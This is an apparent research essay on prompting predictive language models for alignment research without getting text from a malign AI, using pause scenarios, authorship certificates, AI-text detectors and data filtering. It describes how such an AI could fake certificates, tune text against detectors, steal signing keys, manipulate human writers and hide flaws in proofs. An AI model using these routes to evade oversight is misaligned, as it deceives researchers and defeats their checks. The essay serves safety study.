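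Hubinger and colleagues also suggest building a dataset now, large and rich enough to train good models for many years. A developer who used it in 2035 would still have a floor set by the year it was collected. Building it would have helped more in January 2023, when they suggested it, than at the end of 2026, because AI systems have since written more of the internet and given people more reasons to worry about them.

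The prompt writer could instead use a model trained on recent data and describe a different past in the prompt. A model trained on text up to 2022 has data that contradicts a prompt reporting a nuclear war in 2020. It might continue the text as if the war had happened, but it could also treat the text as fiction or as the work of a superintelligence that has tampered with the record. Jermyn's ban in 2000 has the same problem with any present-day model. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that models handle such prompts well, but they consider the approach very promising if models turn out to do so, because it would permit long AI-free histories without giving up any data.

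Even a model trained only on old text has evidence about later events, because the model itself exists. From its own size, design or amount of training text, it might infer that somebody went on to build large language models. It could then predict histories that lead to its own creation, even if the prompt describes a pause in AI development. Stopping at the date when the developer actually built the model doesn't fully prevent this, because the model may not be able to identify that date and may predict that it was built earlier.

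### The chance that the model thinks it is in a simulation

Older data doesn't lower a second floor on the probability that the model assigns to AI authorship. A model might believe that its training text comes from a simulation, run by someone who can change what happens in it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a future malign AI could run many such simulations to influence the model's predictions. They call this *anthropic capture*, after anthropic reasoning, which means drawing inferences from your own existence. The name doesn't refer to the company Anthropic.

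The model might suspect from the start that it is in a simulation, or an unlikely prompt might make it suspicious. Adding more observations to the prompt doesn't rule this out, because a simulation could include them too. Suppose the model gives a 0.5% probability to being in a simulation whose operators would produce the pause and then write the solution. Added to a q of 0.1%, this raises the share of untrustworthy answers in the pause example from 17% to 42%. The writer can keep the prompt as ordinary as possible, but an ordinary prompt can't describe much of a pause.

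How serious this is depends on what the model has learned to predict. It might predict only the text that a fixed process will collect from real web pages, in which case a simulated copy of that process would be irrelevant. Or it might consider every possible source of its data, including simulations, as Solomonoff induction does. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that weighs all computable explanations. Training doesn't reward a model for considering simulations, so it may never do so, but a sufficiently general search for explanations would include them anyway.

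I find this floor less worrying than the first, because the model must think it might be in a simulation whose operators want to interfere with this particular text. Most simulations could carry on just like the real world. Still, nobody can currently estimate how high this floor is. Hubinger and colleagues expect that ruling it out will take tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which is a much bigger job than writing a careful prompt.

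### What researchers in a paused world can't do

A pause that prevents malign AIs from appearing also stops researchers from studying advanced AI. If AI development stops in 2027, alignment researchers in 2046 will have had 20 years to study the systems of 2027. They may understand those systems extremely well but have learned nothing about problems that only appear in more capable ones. After a nuclear war, they might not have working computers. In Jermyn's world, where even a chip from the late 1970s is a controlled item, nobody could train a neural network of any useful size, so 2,000 years of alignment research would have to be almost entirely theoretical.

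This affects safety as well as usefulness. The calculation assumed that humans still have a 20% chance of solving alignment during the pause. If the lack of systems to study reduces that to 5%, the AI share rises from 17% to 45%. If a war reduces it to 2%, the share is 67%, close to the 71% expected with no pause. An AI winter could have a similar effect, since funders who lose interest in AI would probably stop paying for alignment research too. Jermyn avoids this by having humanity spend 2% of GDP on alignment, but that adds another unlikely event to the scenario.

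The harm is smaller for ordinary posts, which humans are sure to write as long as the forum survives. With a q of 0.1%, the pause reduces the AI share for these posts 20 years ahead from 33% to 4%. A pause conditional is probably most useful when it describes a long, plausible slowdown and the request is for whatever researchers happened to publish.

Some of that work would be more useful than the rest. A proof about idealized agents holds in any world, though somebody still has to show that it applies to real systems. An experimental result from a paused world is only a prediction of what an experiment would find, and it concerns systems that may differ from the ones we go on to build. Readers could repeat some experiments on current models, but they couldn't check claims about systems more capable than any that exist, which are the claims they would most want to check.

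## Asking for evidence that a human wrote the text

A prompt writer can ask for a text that comes with evidence of human authorship. Unlike a pause conditional, this method selects among the texts in the predicted author's world without changing that world. If the prompt reports that a researcher filmed herself writing the article, or that she signed a statement saying she used no AI, there is some reason to predict a human author. An observation that serves this purpose is an *authorship certificate*.

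Most of the possible certificates already appear in the literature, but for a different purpose. Hubinger and colleagues would use a trusted address and date, later sightings of the text, and outside reviews to stop the model from predicting a parody. They also suggest a first appearance on a day other than April 1, coverage by reliable news outlets, and cryptographically signed statements from alignment researchers that the solution is valid.

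They don't propose any of these to rule out an AI author, so using signed testimonials for this purpose extends their idea. Asking for a recording of the writer at work would extend it further. The paper mentions a camera pointed at an alignment researcher's desk, but only as an example of something a model might predict. james.lucassen and evhub would ask for a paper that "persons X, Y, and Z" approve with high confidence. They want the approval to show that the paper is correct, and they warn that asking for it increases the risk of getting a manipulative AI's work.

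Evidence against parody is not always evidence against an AI author. Someone who writes an April Fools' post has little reason to collect researchers' signatures for it, but a malign AI that wants people to trust its text has a strong reason to.

### What a certificate does to the odds

Let f be the chance that a malign AI's text would carry the certificate, and g the chance that a human's text would. By Bayes' rule, including the certificate in the prompt multiplies the odds that the author is a malign AI rather than a human by f/g.

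In the running example, the AI share for ordinary posts 20 years ahead is 33%, or odds of one to two. Suppose that 20% of human posts would carry the certificate and only 1% of posts by malign AIs would. The odds then fall to one to 40, and the AI share to 2.4%. But if malign AIs would always obtain the certificate, the odds rise to five to two, and the share to 71%. The certificate lowers the AI share only if f, the fraction of malign AI posts that would carry it, is below 20%.

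If a malign AI can fake nearly any observation, f is close to 100%, and a certificate is harmful unless nearly all human text carries it too. This favors ordinary certificates over impressive ones. If all human posts would carry a certificate, f can't be larger than g, so at worst the share stays at 33%. If only one human post in a thousand would carry it, the certificate helps only if f is below 0.1%.

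Adding certificates can make things worse. Suppose one malign AI in ten can fake every certificate and the other nine can fake none, so f is 10%. A certificate that 20% of human posts carry lowers the share from 33% to 20%. If a second certificate is equally common among human posts and independent of the first, only 4% of human posts carry both. The AIs that can fake one can also fake the other, so f is still 10%, and the share rises to 56%. With three such certificates, it is 86%.

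Hubinger and colleagues expect that adding more observations, which they call "getting more cameras", will be enough to guard against parody. It may not be enough to guard against a malign AI.

### Web addresses and known authors

Nearly every post on the Alignment Forum has the forum's address, whether a human or an AI wrote it. So f and g are both close to 100%, and the address doesn't change the odds of an AI author. The address can matter more when the prompt writer is choosing between sites.

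In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains AI text. They ran automatic detectors on a sample of more than 5 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The figure was 29.5% for .com addresses, but only 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. It was also lower on the sites most central to the web's network of links (11.6%) than on the least central (27.5%).

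The odds of AI text are therefore about a fifth as high on a .edu page as on an average page. But this ratio describes the AI text on the web today, and a malign AI that wanted researchers to read its work would pick the sites they trust. The difference between sites may also shrink, since the share of AI text on .edu pages nearly tripled between early 2024 and August 2026.

The prompt can also name an author whose writing is in the model's training data. Someone with hundreds of posts from before 2022 has a record that a later AI can't add to that data. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that models recognize many individual writers surprisingly well. They gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author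 of 46% of arXiv papers published after its training data ended.

A prompt writer could find out in advance which authors a model knows. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, named the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all. But a model that recognizes someone's style may not be able to predict what they would discover. A malign AI could also publish under the researcher's name, so f depends on how often such AIs would use an established identity instead of inventing a new one. g falls as the horizon grows, because fewer of the people writing in 2046 will have a record from before 2022.

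### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. The check doesn't establish who wrote the document, because an AI could write it and then either sign it with a stolen key or persuade the key's owner to sign it.

The content of the signed statement also matters. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, researchers sign that a textbook contains a valid solution. A malign AI would write its textbook to win that endorsement, while most human attempts at a full solution would not deserve it. If half of the AI's attempts and a tenth of the human ones convinced the researchers, the testimonials would multiply the odds of an AI author by five. Independent reviews of the work's quality have the same weakness.

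"I wrote this without using AI" is a better statement to ask for. Writing more convincingly doesn't help an AI obtain it. The AI would need a stolen key, or a person who is willing to lie or doesn't realize where the text came from. If researchers routinely signed such statements, g would be high too.

Another problem is that the writer of a prompt can't include a genuine signature, because a signature depends on every character of the document and the model hasn't produced the document yet. A capable model might detect that an invented signature fails the check. The writer therefore has to leave the signature out and report only that somebody checked it and found it valid, and an AI can fake such a report without breaking any cryptography. Researchers could partly get around this by signing a pledge today never to publish AI-written text under their key. A prompt could include that pledge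 with its genuine signature, though the model would still have to infer whether they kept it.

Provenance standards extend signatures to the history of a file. The best-known one, C2PA, is mainly for images, audio and video. It attaches a signed record of which device or program made the file and how people edited it afterwards. If someone retypes an AI's essay in a text editor, a C2PA-style record can accurately list the text editor as the source without showing that an AI wrote the essay. Watermarks, the hidden patterns that some AI developers build into their models' output, can identify text as AI-written. The lack of a watermark is weak evidence of a human author, because a malign AI has no reason to include one.

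### Filming the writer at work

A recording shows who typed the text but not where the sentences came from. The writer could be copying from a second screen or repeating what an AI suggested the day before. Months of footage that included drafts and dead ends would be harder to fake than an afternoon's, so asking for it would lower f. But hardly any researchers film months of their work, so g would be tiny.

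A research group could raise g by routinely filming its members. Hubinger and colleagues note that if people can build a camera, they can add its recordings to the training data. A model that can predict video could then learn what the group's recordings look like, and the group could prompt it for a later one. The group would have to start filming years before it needed the recordings, and filming would raise g only for the group's own members.

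Hubinger and colleagues point out that if an invented video in the prompt subtly violates the laws of physics, the model may infer that it comes from an animated film. Having another AI generate the video could avoid such mistakes, but the model might detect that an AI made it and start predicting that AI's output. They suggest instead using a second model's description of the observation. For example, the prompt could include a classifier's report that a picture contains a dog, but not the picture itself.

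### Passing an AI detector

The same approach works for authorship, since the prompt can report that a detector classified the article as human-written. Recent detectors make such a report look like strong evidence. Desai and colleagues tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on tens of thousands of documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by humans, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the main finding is that general-purpose models now match Pangram.

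If the predicted forum screens every post, f is 3% and g is close to 100%, so the AI share falls from 33% to 1.5%. Since nearly all human posts pass, the AI share can't rise much above 33% even if every malign AI passes. That makes a routine detector check safer than a rare and impressive certificate, but only if the forum checks all its posts. If it publishes verdicts for only a few articles, g falls to the chance that a human article is one of them.

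The 3% comes from ordinary models that mostly weren't trying to evade detection, and a malign AI would test its text against the detector before posting it. Detectors also have to keep up with new models. The detector in *MELD* (2026) flagged 47% of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category in January 2026 but only 30% in June. The paper suggests that the AI systems' writing style may have changed. If results can change that much in six months, a detector's error rate today is a poor guide to its error rate in 2046. The predicted forum would presumably use a newer detector, but the forum's authors would also be using newer AIs.

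A prompt writer might also run an AI-text detector on the model's output. This can remove some bad outputs, but it can't establish who the predicted author is, because a language model generated all of the text whoever that author is. The detector may flag text because the model predicted an AI author or because the model is bad at imitating a human one, and it may pass text whose predicted author is a malign AI posing as a human.

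### Whether models infer authorship from the text

Certificates matter only if the model has beliefs about authors. In 2022 the main evidence for such beliefs was a sample in which text-davinci-002 credited its own article to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues took this to mean that the model put most of its probability on an AI author. But they had set the model to always choose the most probable next token, so the sample shows which token ranked first at each step but not by how much.

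The newer evidence is much stronger. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text's prose, and which of them came up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, got both right 59% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 91% of the time. Accuracy was closely correlated with the models' general ability, so a model capable enough to predict good research would probably be good at recognizing AI text.

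But they asked the models directly and had them list their evidence before answering, which doesn't show that a model uses the same knowledge when it merely continues a text. It probably does to some extent, since knowing the kind of author helps to predict the next word. A prompt writer should therefore avoid having an AI draft the reviews, news reports and earlier posts in the prompt. Pages of prose that the model recognizes as AI-written would weaken a statement that a human wrote the article.

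Desai and colleagues also tested how dates affect the judgment by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. For Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, this changed at most four verdicts about either the prose or the ideas, no more than would change if the models were asked again. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, it changed 29 verdicts about ideas from human to AI. So for the strongest models, which judge mainly by the writing itself, an old date in a text is weak evidence of human authorship. Nobody has run the same test with dates far in the future, where a model might give AI authorship a much higher probability.

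### When a human writes down an AI's ideas

Most of these certificates concern who wrote the words, so a malign AI could get around them by manipulating a human into writing what it wants. The person could then honestly sign the statement, appear in the recording and pass the detector.

Judging the ideas separately might catch some text that people wrote from an AI's ideas. One dataset that Desai and colleagues used contains stories written this way. Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as an AI's in 98% of these stories, compared with 68% for a detector built for the purpose and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. If nearly all human ideas pass the check, as they did with these detectors, the AI share falls from 33% to about 1% with Fable's error rate, but only to 26% with Argon's.

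Even the 98% may not hold for research. An AI's plot for a short story may have recognizable patterns that an argument in a technical paper lacks, and the AI behind these stories wasn't trying to hide its involvement. A malign AI could also influence a researcher more subtly, for example by recommending papers or by praising one idea over another. The researcher's own ideas would then develop in the direction the AI intended, and the text might contain nothing to detect.

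### Removing AI text from the training data

A developer could address authorship during training instead of in the prompt, by removing all AI-written text from the data. The model would still read a great deal about AI systems, but nothing written by them. Hubinger and colleagues hope it would learn that its training text is collected only from human writing, and so would never predict an AI author, even in a world full of AIs. Unlike training only on old text, this lets the developer keep recent documents that humans wrote.

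They raise three objections. The first is that the filter has to be practically perfect, because a model that has seen any AI text can no longer learn that such text never appears. This would be hard to achieve on web data. An average crawl in Visokay and colleagues' study contains 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyze. If 24% of them contain AI text and the filter catches 97% of those, about 11 million get through, which is nearly 1% of the remaining pages. The filter would miss a larger share of the pages that AI had only edited.

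The model could still learn that AI text is rare, which would help somewhat. But the AI-written pages that get past the filter are the ones that look most human, so the model might learn that AI text does appear in its data as long as it looks human, and a malign AI's text would fit that description quite well.

The second objection is that nobody knows how to control what a model learns about the way its data was collected. It might learn that its data never includes AI text, or only that the data hasn't included any so far. In the second case, the model could still respond to a prompt dated 2046 with a post written by an AI.

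The third objection is that even a perfect filter would let through text written by humans whom a malign AI had manipulated. Hubinger and colleagues consider this perhaps the most serious objection.

Tagging AI text in the training data may be better than deleting it. Hubinger and colleagues list a version of this among their open problems, using the tags to tell when the model is predicting another AI. A prompt writer could also ask for a document tagged as human-written. Because the AI text stays in the data, the model would have no reason to learn that such text never appears, and a few tagging mistakes would only make the tag somewhat less reliable. With a filter that misses 3% of AI text and rarely flags humans, the tag has the same f and g as the detector's verdict. It also has the same weakness against an AI that tries to avoid detection.

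james.lucassen and evhub discuss a different filter, which would remove text that makes the model expect a manipulative AI, whoever wrote it. This lowers the AI share by changing the model's beliefs about the world. But it also makes the model less capable, so its research may no longer be good enough to use. For predicting alignment research the cost could be especially high, since that research discusses dangerous AI constantly.

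They also ask whether developers could train a model to accept statements from an "omniscient narrator", which would be true of the predicted world even if nobody in it had observed them. A prompt could then state that a human wrote the text, and f would be zero. Training such a model would be difficult because the developer would need examples whose labels are always true. In practice the labels would record what the developer believes about each author, so the model might learn that the narrator can be wrong too.

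### Work that humans and AI do together

So far we have treated each author as either a human or an AI, but a growing share of research mixes the two. *SnapJudge* (2026) applies a detector to one proof from each of a sample of mathematical papers on arXiv. The detector's developers set it to flag only 0.01% of human passages by mistake, and it classified 17.6% of the proofs as AI-generated in August 2026. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a classifier marked 19.2% of 12,101 abstracts of Japanese grant projects for the 2026 fiscal year as AI-generated, compared with almost none for 2022. Both results are based on wording, so they don't show how much of the thinking AI did.

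It is also unclear how much AI involvement a certificate should rule out. In one dataset from Desai and colleagues' study, a text counts as AI prose after an AI edit that typically changes 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Even Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly in only 81% of texts that combined human ideas with AI prose.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows the opposite error, where detectors label human writing as AI-written. Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, rarely did this with essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had more false positives when the researchers also counted essays labeled "mixed", and Pangram's rate rose sharply. It is therefore easier to get evidence that an AI didn't write the whole text than evidence that no AI was involved.

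Requiring no AI involvement excludes useful research, such as the work of a mathematician who had a harmless model tidy up a proof. It also favors researchers who avoid AI, who may get less done. It can also make the certificate less effective. The first example assumed that 20% of human posts would carry the certificate, so an f of 1% lowered the AI share from 33% to 2.4%. If nearly everyone uses AI by 2046 and only 2% of human posts qualify, the same f lowers the share only to 20%.

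The prompt writer could accept AI assistance as long as a human chose the question and checked every step. That would raise g again and keep much more of the research. But the assistant could be a malign AI, and the human checking its work may miss a flaw it has hidden. For a date 20 years ahead, the writer may have to choose between a certificate that hardly any researchers can meet and one that lets an AI do most of the thinking.

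## Setting the size of the request and combining the remedies

The date, the world and the evidence in a prompt all make an AI author less likely. A prompt writer can also make a human author more likely by asking for something that humans would probably write anyway.

Suppose the date in the running example is five years ahead, and a pause has a 5% probability and lowers the yearly risk to 0.1%. The AI share is about 5% if humans have a 50% chance of writing the requested article, and 72% if they have a 1% chance. This difference comes entirely from the size of the request, since the date and the pause are the same in both cases.

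A model can't write anything beyond its own ability, whoever it is predicting, so a bigger request doesn't always bring back better text to justify the extra risk. Hubinger and colleagues accept that an excessive request will often bring out the best the model can do, but a smaller request would have brought out the same quality with a lower AI share. They therefore advise against asking for a full solution to alignment until a model can produce one. They use the term *capability elicitation frontier* for the level at which a request just matches the model's ability.

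### Finding the right size

To find that level, Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing requests from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the output for each in turn, and stopping when it no longer improves. In the example, the list might start with whatever is on the forum that day (an AI share of 2%). Next could come a good survey that humans have an even chance of writing (5%), then a new result with a one-in-ten chance (20%), and finally a full solution with a one-in-a-hundred chance (72%).

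Measuring quality usually means reading the output, so the order of the requests matters. Somebody who reads one output for each of the first three requests, and stops because the third is no better than the second, has a 26% chance of having read something by a malign AI. Somebody who starts with the full solution runs a 72% risk with the first output. Even in the right order, the reader has to go one request too far to find out that quality has stopped improving. One output per request is also too few to measure quality well, but reading ten of the surveys would carry a 39% risk by itself.

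A program could do much of the measuring instead. The prompt writer could give the model technical problems whose answers appeared after its training data ended, and change only the described author, from an average forum member to the best team in the field. If the marks stop rising at "an experienced researcher", there is no reason to describe anyone better. Problems with known answers are only a stand-in for open research, though. Marks can also keep rising because the model has switched from predicting a human to predicting an AI that writes better answers, so a sudden jump among the most capable authors described is a reason to stop.

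Some models would let the user set the level directly. A *decision transformer* learns from text with scores attached and predicts the score before the text, so a user can ask for a moderate score instead of the highest. Hubinger and colleagues like this control, but they warn that a careless user can as easily ask for a score above anything in the training data.

No request is worth making below a certain limit, which james.lucassen and evhub calculate by multiplying the model's odds that a malign AI exists by the odds that some other plan would succeed. If the model assigns a 0.1% probability to a malign AI existing and the best alternative plan has a 10% chance of working, the limit for a request dated today is about one in 9,000. At that point the output has only a 10% chance of being free of a malign AI, so even a perfect answer would be no better than the alternative. They don't expect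 anyone to need to make a request close to this limit.

Dividing a request into smaller ones helps only if the parts are hard. Suppose a problem has two independent parts, and humans have a 1% chance of having solved each of them today. A single request for both has an AI share of 91%. Two separate requests have a share of 9% each, so the chance that neither answer comes from a malign AI is 83%. If the prompt for one part contains the answer to the other, the small probabilities multiply again.

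If humans have a 90% chance of succeeding at one part and a 10% chance at the other, the risk is about 1% either way. james.lucassen and evhub argue that people gain nothing by doing the easy part themselves, because they would fail one time in ten and the whole plan would succeed 89% of the time instead of 99%. That comparison assumes the model can write whatever the predicted humans would have written. With a weaker model, the writer may have to divide the work anyway.

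### The max-human limit

No choice of wording helps with a request above the max-human level, because only an AI could meet it. Hubinger and colleagues think that without remedies, prompting may become unsafe as soon as the request exceeds what a median human would do. They hope careful prompts can raise this limit to the max-human level, but they don't expect to raise it further, so they accept that the approach can't align models of unlimited ability. They hope models below the limit will do enough useful research to help align the ones above it.

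In practice the boundary is probably lower, because the max-human level describes what people could conceivably do and the AI share depends on how likely they are to do it. If the model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to a team of highly capable people coming together under perfect conditions, the AI share is already 50% before the prompt requires anything difficult.

Asking for a smaller improvement adds much less risk of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting one researcher who is in a good mood and slept well the night before, since a person's best and worst days differ greatly. They think a long string of somebody's best days could be "incredibly helpful", but the prompt writer should ask for each day separately. If one day in five is that good and the days are independent, ten in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, far below the floor. If ten separate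 prompts dated today each report one good day, the AI share is 0.5% for each prompt, and the chance that any of the ten has a malign author is about 5%.

### Asking the model what to ask

A writer who can't think of a good prompt could have the model predict what researchers will have learned about prompting predictive models. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a better starting point than asking for a solution to alignment, because humans are more likely to make progress on it. If humans have a 50% chance of writing a good prompting guide within five years and a 1% chance of solving alignment, the chance that the predicted text has an AI author is 5% for the guide and 72% for the alignment solution, as calculated earlier.

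A malign AI might have written the guide and recommended a conditional that it could easily fake. The next prompt would then be worse than one the writer made up. But a recommended prompt is at least short, and the writer can use the model to estimate how probable its conditional is, as with any other prompt.

The predicted researchers might also conclude that there is no safe way to prompt for powerful results. In that case, a careful developer that built a large predictive model hoping to find one could have wasted its lead over less careful rivals. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to estimate the chance of success before relying on this method. Working on the problem now also raises the chance that the model will predict success later, which makes the request safer.

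james.lucassen and evhub suggest using hindsight in a similar way. Suppose researchers spent five years on one approach, and it failed. They now know that another would have worked, and that they chose between the two for fairly accidental reasons. They could then take a model trained on text from before the choice and describe a world in which they chose the other approach. The prompt has to include only the accident, which may be quite likely, and not the discovery that followed from it.

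### Naming a safer way to build AI

In case an AI wrote the text after all, the prompt can also include a statement that researchers agree on one relatively safe method for building advanced AI, which makes any AI author more likely to be harmless. Hubinger and colleagues give imitative amplification and whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) as examples of such methods.

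They don't think this works as a main strategy, because somebody has to know a safe method first, and a developer who knew one could just use it. News reports that say the method works but describe it only vaguely can help if the model is unsure whether it works. If the model is confident that the method doesn't work, the reports are evidence that the predicted world is mistaken or that somebody is manipulating it. They think the idea is more useful as a fallback.

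Even as a fallback, adding the agreement can do harm. Suppose such an agreement has a 50% chance of happening without any AI involvement and would make half of the later malign AIs harmless. For ordinary posts 20 years ahead with no pause, adding it lowers the AI share from 33% to 17%. But for the article with an even chance in the five-year pause, adding it raises the share from 5% to 8%. Most of the remaining risk there comes from an AI that already exists, and an agreement about future AI can't change how it was built. The fallback therefore suits prompts with a distant date and no pause, which are the most dangerous without it.

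### Proofs that a computer can check

Another response is to accept that a malign AI may have written the text and ask only for text that can't do harm. A *machine-checkable proof* is a mathematical proof written so that a program can verify every step. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn first uses such proofs as evidence of skill. The prompt reports that Alice solved 47 open problems and that three proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers confirmed her solutions. But an AI that controls the predicted world could also control its checkers and researchers. Jermyn therefore proposes asking Alice for some of the proofs and running them through a checker in the real world.

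Formal proof checking protects readers against false proofs but not against a malign author, who can write valid ones. A theorem about an idealized agent may rest on an assumption that real systems don't satisfy, and an author who wants to mislead would put the flaw there. Reporting 47 solved problems also makes it very improbable that Alice is human. Hubinger and colleagues object that people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI, and that any checking system probably has weaknesses, especially if a human then reads the text.

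The protection is strongest when nobody reads the proof. The prompt writer could state the theorem, have a program check the model's proof, and learn only whether it passed. Even a very capable author can do little with a single yes or no. But if the proof passes, the prompt writer knows only that the theorem is true, not why, which is much less useful for further research.

### One prompt from start to finish

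Suppose a research group wants to know how to detect a language model that is hiding what it knows. The simplest approach is to prompt for a full solution to alignment in 20 years, but that prompt has an AI share of 71%. The group can improve on it in four steps. The probabilities below are invented, as before, and in practice the group would have to use the model's own.

james.lucassen and evhub point out that a prompt can only produce text, not a researcher's unwritten skill or a political victory. A review article is a good thing to request because most of its value is in its text. The group asks for a review of which detection methods worked and which failed. If humans have an 80% chance of writing one in 20 years, the AI share falls to 38%. The group gives up the full solution, which the model probably couldn't have produced.

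Dating the review ten years ahead, in 2036, lowers the humans' chance to 70% but leaves less time for a malign AI to appear. The share falls to 24%, and the group loses ten years of results. Before going further, the group should check that the model treats 2036 as a real date.

**The world.** The group adds news reports that no company has trained a larger model since 2027, without giving a cause. The model gives such a halt a 5% probability. Researchers then have only older systems to study, so their chance of writing a good review falls to 60%, but the AI share falls to 5%. Of the four changes, this one reduces the AI share most, but it also limits the research most.

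The forum in this example already requires authors to declare that they wrote their posts, and nearly everyone complies. The prompt therefore includes the declaration, which 95% of human posts and half of those by malign AIs would carry. This lowers the chance that a predicted post is by a malign AI to 2.6%, with almost no loss of useful output. Someone who read ten such posts would still have a 23% chance of reading at least one by a malign AI.

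The finished prompt consists of a few short human-written news reports, the forum's address, the date, the declaration and the title of the review.

Adding a condition can raise the AI share even when it makes a good review more likely. Jermyn's AI-free world spends 2% of its GDP on alignment, and a report of such spending would raise the chance of a good review from 60% to 90%. But if such spending has only a 1% chance of happening during the pause, and an existing malign AI would always arrange it, the AI share jumps from 2.6% to 54%. If the AI would arrange it only one time in ten, the share is 11%. The group would do better to report only that funding rose. If that has an even chance of happening and raises the humans' chance of a good review to 65%, the share is 4%, still higher than with no funding report. james.lucassen and evhub give the general rule of using the broadest condition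 that is enough for the purpose.

Conditions added for safety have the same problem. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers describing the predicted researcher as sceptical that the world is a simulation, so that the researcher doesn't act on that idea. The post notes that each such condition can move the predicted world further from the ordinary one.

The best combination also depends on the floor, which is the probability the model assigns to a malign AI already existing. If the floor is 1% instead of 0.1%, the finished prompt has an AI share of 16%. Without the pause, the share would be 15%, and the researchers would have newer systems to study.

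Experiments could at least show how real models respond as a prompt becomes stranger. The open problems Hubinger and colleagues listed in 2023 include comparing the effects of telling a model that production of AI chips has fallen significantly, that all AIs have spontaneously melted, or that it is currently ancient Greece. They also wanted to know whether mentioning something like an earthquake in Taiwan makes a model worse at other tasks. A group could test its own additions in the same way on problems with known answers before using them in a prompt for new research.

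### The remedies side by side

The signs in the last column are worth looking for, preferably with a program, though a malign AI that poses well enough as a human may not show any of them.

| Remedy | What it lowers | What it costs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller request | The chance that only an AI could have met it | Ambitious results | Quality stays level, or suddenly jumps, as requests get harder |
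| Nearer date | The time in which a malign AI can appear | Years of serial research | The model predicts openly AI-written posts by that date |
| Short parallel runs | The proportion of text by malign AIs | Results that build on each other | Runs repeat each other, or one needs another's answer |
| Pause in AI development | The yearly chance of a new malign AI | Research on more capable systems | The model finds the pause hardly more likely than a hidden AI |
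| Older training data | The floor | Recent knowledge and some ability | The output mentions later events or is too weak to use |
| Authorship certificate | The odds of an AI author, if AIs carry it less often than humans | Work by people who can't meet it | The model still names an AI when it fills in the author |
| Asking the model what to ask | The size of the first request | An extra round of reading | It recommends a very improbable prompt |
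| Safer method of building AI | The chance that a later AI author is malign | Some of the prompt's plausibility | The model gives the method little chance of working |
| Machine-checkable proof | The harm a malign author can do | Everything that nobody can state as a theorem | The proof passes, but its assumptions don't fit real systems |

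## What the remedies cost against other ways of getting the research

A careful prompt still carries some risk, so it has to be better than what people would do without it. james.lucassen and evhub divide the ways the effort can fail into three groups. Dangerous AI can arrive before researchers have a solution. The model can predict text written by a manipulative AI, and researchers can act on it. Or researchers can cause harm some other way, for instance by building an AI themselves with a method that doesn't work.

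The effort succeeds only if it avoids running out of time, predicting a manipulative AI, and other harm, so the chances of avoiding each one multiply. Suppose the risk of running out of time is 50%, the risk of other harm is 20%, and nobody uses a predictive model. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If asking a model for research halves the first risk to 25% but adds a 25% risk of predicting a manipulative AI, the chance of success rises to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 45%. It rises even though the added risk is as large as the reduction in the first, because the manipulative text only makes a difference in cases where the researchers would otherwise have succeeded.

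The first points of risk accepted from the model are the most worthwhile. When the risk of running out of time is 50% and the risk from the model is zero, it is worth accepting about two points of model risk to cut the risk of running out of time by one point. Once both risks are at 25%, the rate is one for one. james.lucassen and evhub therefore describe the risk from the model as a new resource to draw on, since it stays near zero until somebody starts using models this way.

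Most of the remedies lower the AI share but also yield less research. In the running example, moving the date from 20 years ahead to five cuts the AI share for ordinary posts from 33% to 10%, but the researchers lose 15 years of results. Suppose they would have a 60% chance of finishing in time with the longer research and a 50% chance with the shorter. After accounting for the AI share, the nearer date is better, with a 45% chance of success compared with 40%. If the shorter research gives them only a 40% chance of finishing in time, their chance of success with the nearer date falls to 36%, and the distant date is better.

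### When asking the model beats acting without it

Consider a plan that has a chance c of working if people simply carry it out. They can instead describe a world in which it worked and have the model predict the resulting research. Let n be the probability the model assigns to a world free of malign AI before anyone adds a condition. On the assumption that a malign AI would always fake the plan's success, the chance that humans wrote the answer is

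nc / (nc + 1 − n).

A little algebra shows that this is greater than c whenever c is less than 2 − 1/n.

| Chance of a malign AI (1 − n) | Chance of a human answer if c is 10% | Chance of a human answer if c is 50% | Asking is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 82% | 89% |
| 40% | 13% | 43% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | never |

Asking the model for the research is better than nearly any other plan when the floor on its probability of a malign AI is low, but by 50% it is no longer better than any other plan. Hubinger and colleagues also conclude that conditioning can do much better than hoping when the model's probability of a malign AI is well under a half.

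james.lucassen and evhub deliberately count the chance of an existing malign AI against the prompt but not against the plan. They assume that if such an AI already exists in the real world, people have lost whatever they do, so they compare the options only in worlds where it doesn't exist. The model can't be sure that it is in one of those worlds, so n still matters.

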